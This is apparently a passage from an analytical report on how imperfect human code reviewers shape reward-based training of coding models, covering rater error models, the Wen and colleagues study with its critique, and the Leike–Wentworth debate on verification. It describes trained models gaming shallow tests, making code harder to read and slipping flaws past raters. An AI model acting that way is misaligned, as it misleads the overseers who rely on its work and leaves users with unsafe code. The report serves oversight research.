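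The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that all programs of the same length have the same expected number of defects. In practice some programs are much better than others, and finding no defects suggests that a program is one of the better ones. Suppose that half of the 2,000-line programs average 0.5 defects and the other half average 3.5. The overall mean is still two, but an approved program now has a 33% chance of being defective instead of 63%.

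### Ranking two defective programs

If nearly every large program has a defect, asking raters whether a program is correct gives little information. Developers can instead ask raters which of two programs is better. Suppose one program has two defects and the other has four, and the rater prefers whichever seems to have fewer, choosing at random if they seem to have the same number.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.25 |
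|---|---|---|
| Rater finds fewer defects in the better program | 66% | 49% |
| Rater finds the same number in both | 23% | 35% |
| Rater finds fewer defects in the worse program | 11% | 16% |
| Better program wins, with ties split evenly | 77% | 66% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a rater who finds only a quarter of the defects is still of some use.

Rankings also remain more reliable than approvals as programs grow. If the two programs had 20 and 40 defects and the rater still found half of them, the rater would pick the better one more than 99% of the time. A rater who had no extra time for the extra code might find only 5% of the defects, but would still pick the better program about 72% of the time.

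However, this assumes that defects are equally easy to find in both programs. If the program with two defects is clear enough that the rater finds half of them, but the program with four is so tangled that the rater finds only a quarter, the better program wins just 49% of the time. A model could then earn as much reward by making its code harder to read as by removing half its defects. Counting defects also treats them all as equally serious, so a rater may prefer a program that can delete the wrong files over one with two minor faults.

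### Random misses and shared blind spots

An occasional wrong rating does little harm if other ratings outweigh it. Whether they do depends on why the rater was wrong.

Suppose a model sometimes writes the file-deletion function with the unsafe path check and sometimes writes a safe version, which works out the file's real location before checking it. The model earns a reward of 1 when a rater approves the function and 0 when a rater rejects it.

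| What raters do | Average reward, unsafe version | Average reward, safe version | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a 50% chance of noticing the flaw | 0.5 | 1.0 | Safe version |
| None notices the flaw | 1.0 | 1.0 | Neither |
| None notices the flaw, and 10% reject the safe version because its extra step confuses them | 1.0 | 0.9 | Unsafe version |

If raters miss the flaw at random, one rating can easily be wrong, but the chance that ten raters all approve the unsafe version is only 0.1%. If none of them knows the two-dot trick, a thousand ratings are no better than one. If the safe version puts some raters off, more ratings make the wrong preference more certain.

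The same difference determines how much a second reviewer helps. At p = 0.5, an approved program of 2,000 lines has a 63% chance of being defective. Requiring approval from two reviewers who miss defects independently lowers this to 39%. But if every reviewer can see the same half of the defects and none of the rest, the chance stays at 63%.

Theory and experiments both suggest that training can cope with a lot of random error. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a common training method in which a model makes several attempts at a task and training favours those that score above the group's average. They found that the direction of learning depends on a quantity called Youden's index:

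J = share of correct programs approved − share of incorrect programs approved

A perfect rater has J = 1, and one who flips a coin has J = 0. For example, a rater who approves 90% of correct programs and 50% of incorrect ones has J = 0.4. In the analysis, the model eventually learns to give correct answers if J is above zero, and errors only slow this down. If J is below zero, training makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python. Its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

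A second experiment also found that random errors did limited damage. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's best average score on unit tests was 0.892 when the checker accepted 5% of bad answers and rejected 5% of good ones. The best score fell to 0.851 when both rates were 40%. At 50%, the checker's verdicts were no better than chance, and the best score was 0.781, which probably reflects what the model could already do. Nearly all these figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

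These results give some reason not to worry much about raters who are merely careless. But they depend on an assumption, stated in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Raters who usually catch crashes but always overlook unsafe path checks violate this assumption. Their overall J may be well above zero while their J for unsafe path checks is zero, so training would remove the crashes and leave the security flaw.

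In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested how much the pattern of a checker's errors matters. They trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. In some runs each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others many or all problems shared one. The checker accepted the same number of wrong answers in every run.

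Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. Training cut this share to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16% after training, and the model's accuracy was 84% instead of 97%. That average is uncertain because one of the ten runs ended at 56% and half ended below the starting level. At a higher learning rate, though, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

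A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so what it learns from one affects its answers to others. If the checker accepts the answer "17" on one problem and rejects it on 63 others, the 63 rejections also make the model less likely to answer "17" on the one. If the checker accepts "17" everywhere, nothing discourages that answer. Similarly, a rater who misses an unsafe path check once would do little harm if other raters caught the same mistake in other programs, but the model would learn to repeat a mistake that raters missed in every program.

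Li and colleagues found that two fixes to the checker could remove the same number of errors but lead to accuracies 38 percentage points apart. Their task was multiplication, which is very different from software, so the percentages can't be applied to code. The mechanism should apply more widely, because large language models also share parameters across tasks. It suggests that a developer with money for better checking should spend it on mistakes that the model makes repeatedly and raters repeatedly accept.

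### Training a model to pass easy tests

Wen and colleagues studied whether this kind of training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to see. They started with a small open model, Deepseek-Coder-7B, that could solve some competition-style programming problems. Instead of using human ratings, they rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and better than the full set of tests did (0.49).

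Ten students, all experienced in Python, then judged programs that the model had written before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers paid them more for correct verdicts.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts, as a share of all verdicts | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong approvals, as a share of incorrect programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

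The students approved 14 percentage points more programs after training, although the share of correct programs hardly rose. They spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so the extra approvals didn't come from reduced effort.

One reason for the increase is that faulty programs had become better at passing the students' tests. Before training, an incorrect program typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, incorrect programs could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote. One passed four of a student's tests, and the student was certain it was correct, but it passed only 27% of the full set.

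The programs had also become harder to read. Incorrect ones had more complicated branching and fewer helper functions, which split a program into named parts. In one case, a student found the fault in the earlier program just by reading it, because its structure made a missing condition obvious. Students couldn't follow the later program for the same problem, so they relied on three tests, and it passed all three. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

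The model need not have aimed to deceive anyone. The reward penalized only the faults that the two simplest tests exposed, so training removed those and left the others. People who write simple tests will find the remaining faults harder to catch. Some of the programs may also have been less wrong than before. The one that passed 27% of the full tests replaced a program that passed none, and a program that works some of the time is harder to reject than one that never works. But in another case the share of tests passed fell from 58% to 27%, and the student still approved the later program.

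For a comparison in the study's appendix, the researchers also trained the model with a reward for passing all the tests for each problem, and had people judge its programs for 160 of the 250 problems. This model wrote more correct programs, and wrong approvals increased much less. The incomplete reward, rather than training in general, therefore probably caused most of the increase in wrong approvals.

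The study's main weakness is its small number of judges. Nine of the ten students made more errors after training, but the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049, where the usual threshold is 0.05). The students also had ten minutes per program, so professionals with more time would probably have made fewer mistakes on both sets.

If the effect is real, the work on random errors is less reassuring for developers. The students rejected 70% of incorrect programs before training and 52% afterwards, so J can fall during training. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change over time, but their conclusion that errors merely slow learning holds only while J stays above zero.

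### The critique of the experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts; first appeared December 2025) that bugs in the training setup may explain much of what Wen and colleagues found. They accept that rewarding human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but they object that this experiment provides little evidence of how often models do so in ordinary training.

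Most of the critique concerns the other half of the study, in which a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The reward model wasn't given the stories, so it could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded. The software also cut the stories so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model being trained couldn't have worked out the right answer. In those cases, training could teach it little except how to persuade.

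Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the question-answering experiment, with a reward model based on general human preferences. After they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it stayed at about 50%. The change of model accounts for part of the difference. When they restored the original faults and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They didn't repeat the human judgements.

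For programming, Chandna and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem. The software cut off the problem description in roughly 30% to 35% of cases, so the model sometimes lacked information it needed. It also limited each program to 384 tokens, or about 40 lines. They suggest that this limit may have pushed the model towards dense code that people find hard to read.

The critics didn't retrain the programming model, so the measured rise in wrong approvals from 29.6% to 47.9% still stands, but they question its cause. In an earlier version of the critique, they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the programming result. The original researchers replied that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that popular training software also truncates them.

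The model trained on all the tests probably had the same length limits. If so, the limits alone can't explain why wrong approvals rose so much more when the reward covered only two tests. They could still have made the effect larger, for example if dense code mattered most when the tests were easy to pass. Repeating the programming experiment without the limits and with more than ten judges could settle this fairly cheaply.

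The experiment is therefore moderate evidence that a reward based on shallow checks makes faulty code harder for people to reject, but weak evidence about how large the effect is in current systems, which are far more capable and train on much longer texts.

### Whether checking code is easier than writing it

Many plans for supervising AI assume that people can judge work they couldn't have produced themselves. If that is true of code, developers can keep rewards accurate even as models become better programmers than their raters.

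Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defended the assumption in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He pointed out that spectators can tell who is winning a game they play badly, and that shoppers can compare phones they could never build. He also cited peer review at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours in total to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of decisions.

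Wei writes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a team needs years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly check whether the site works. That quick check covers only the features a visitor tries. Uploading a few photographs doesn't show whether an attacker could delete other users' photographs.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that checking is easier than producing only for certain problems, and that people notice those problems because they are easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. This is easy because the writer can choose a simple program, such as one that prints a word and ends. Checking is harder because the checker has to deal with any program, and no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

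Wentworth also considers a customer who receives a large amount of code from a contractor. To prove that the code does what they want, the customer would first have to state exactly what that is, which is often as much work as writing the program. The clinic that wanted patients to be able to "cancel free of charge within 24 hours", for example, would discover that its request had two meanings only when it tried to write a precise version.

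The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because finding a defect, confirming a reported defect and showing that no defects remain are different tasks. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Leike accepts that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a codebase written by a model, but claims they can much more easily confirm a bug that another model flags. For the file-deletion function, a rater who is told that the path `/safe_dir/../important.dat` deletes a file outside the permitted folder could run the function and see this happen within a minute. To show that the function is safe, the rater would have to rule out every other path an attacker might send, including ones that use symbolic links.

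A rater who confirms the model's reports can trust a rejection, but the reliability of an approval depends on how many of the defects the model reports. If the model finds a third of the defects, as the best agent did in CR-Bench-v2, and the rater looks only at its reports, p is at most a third, however careful the rater is. Leike acknowledges that some problems could remain undiscovered, and that proving a bug may take a complicated test, which somebody must also check.

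Whether checking takes less time than writing also depends on how many of the defects the checker has to find. Sumner estimated that porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineer-years, or about 6,000 hours. Reading the Rust code once would take about 1,830 hours, but if each reader independently found half of the defects, finding at least 95% would take five readers and 9,150 hours. Readers who tend to miss the same defects would need more time or would never reach 95%. Engineers porting by hand would have introduced defects too, so these figures don't show that rewriting the code by hand would be safer.

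If raters miss defects at random, finding half of them is enough for rewards to push a model in the right direction. In that case, Leike's view is close to correct for training. Wentworth's concern applies more strongly to defects that no rater recognises, and to programs in which a single security hole would be a disaster.

A rater can also refuse to approve code that is too hard to follow. This answers part of Wentworth's argument, because the rater no longer has to evaluate code regardless of how complicated it is. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, students could say they were unsure, and the researchers counted this as not approving the program. But many students were confident in programs that had passed their tests, even though they hadn't understood the code. A stricter rule would withhold the reward from any program the rater couldn't explain. This would reject some correct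 solutions to inherently complicated problems, and a model might learn to write code that only seems simple.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike made an exception for code that might be dangerous to run. He wrote that if people must review it without running it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He had in mind a model that hides flaws on purpose, but training that rewards approval can favour well-hidden flaws even without that intention, because raters reject programs with obvious flaws.
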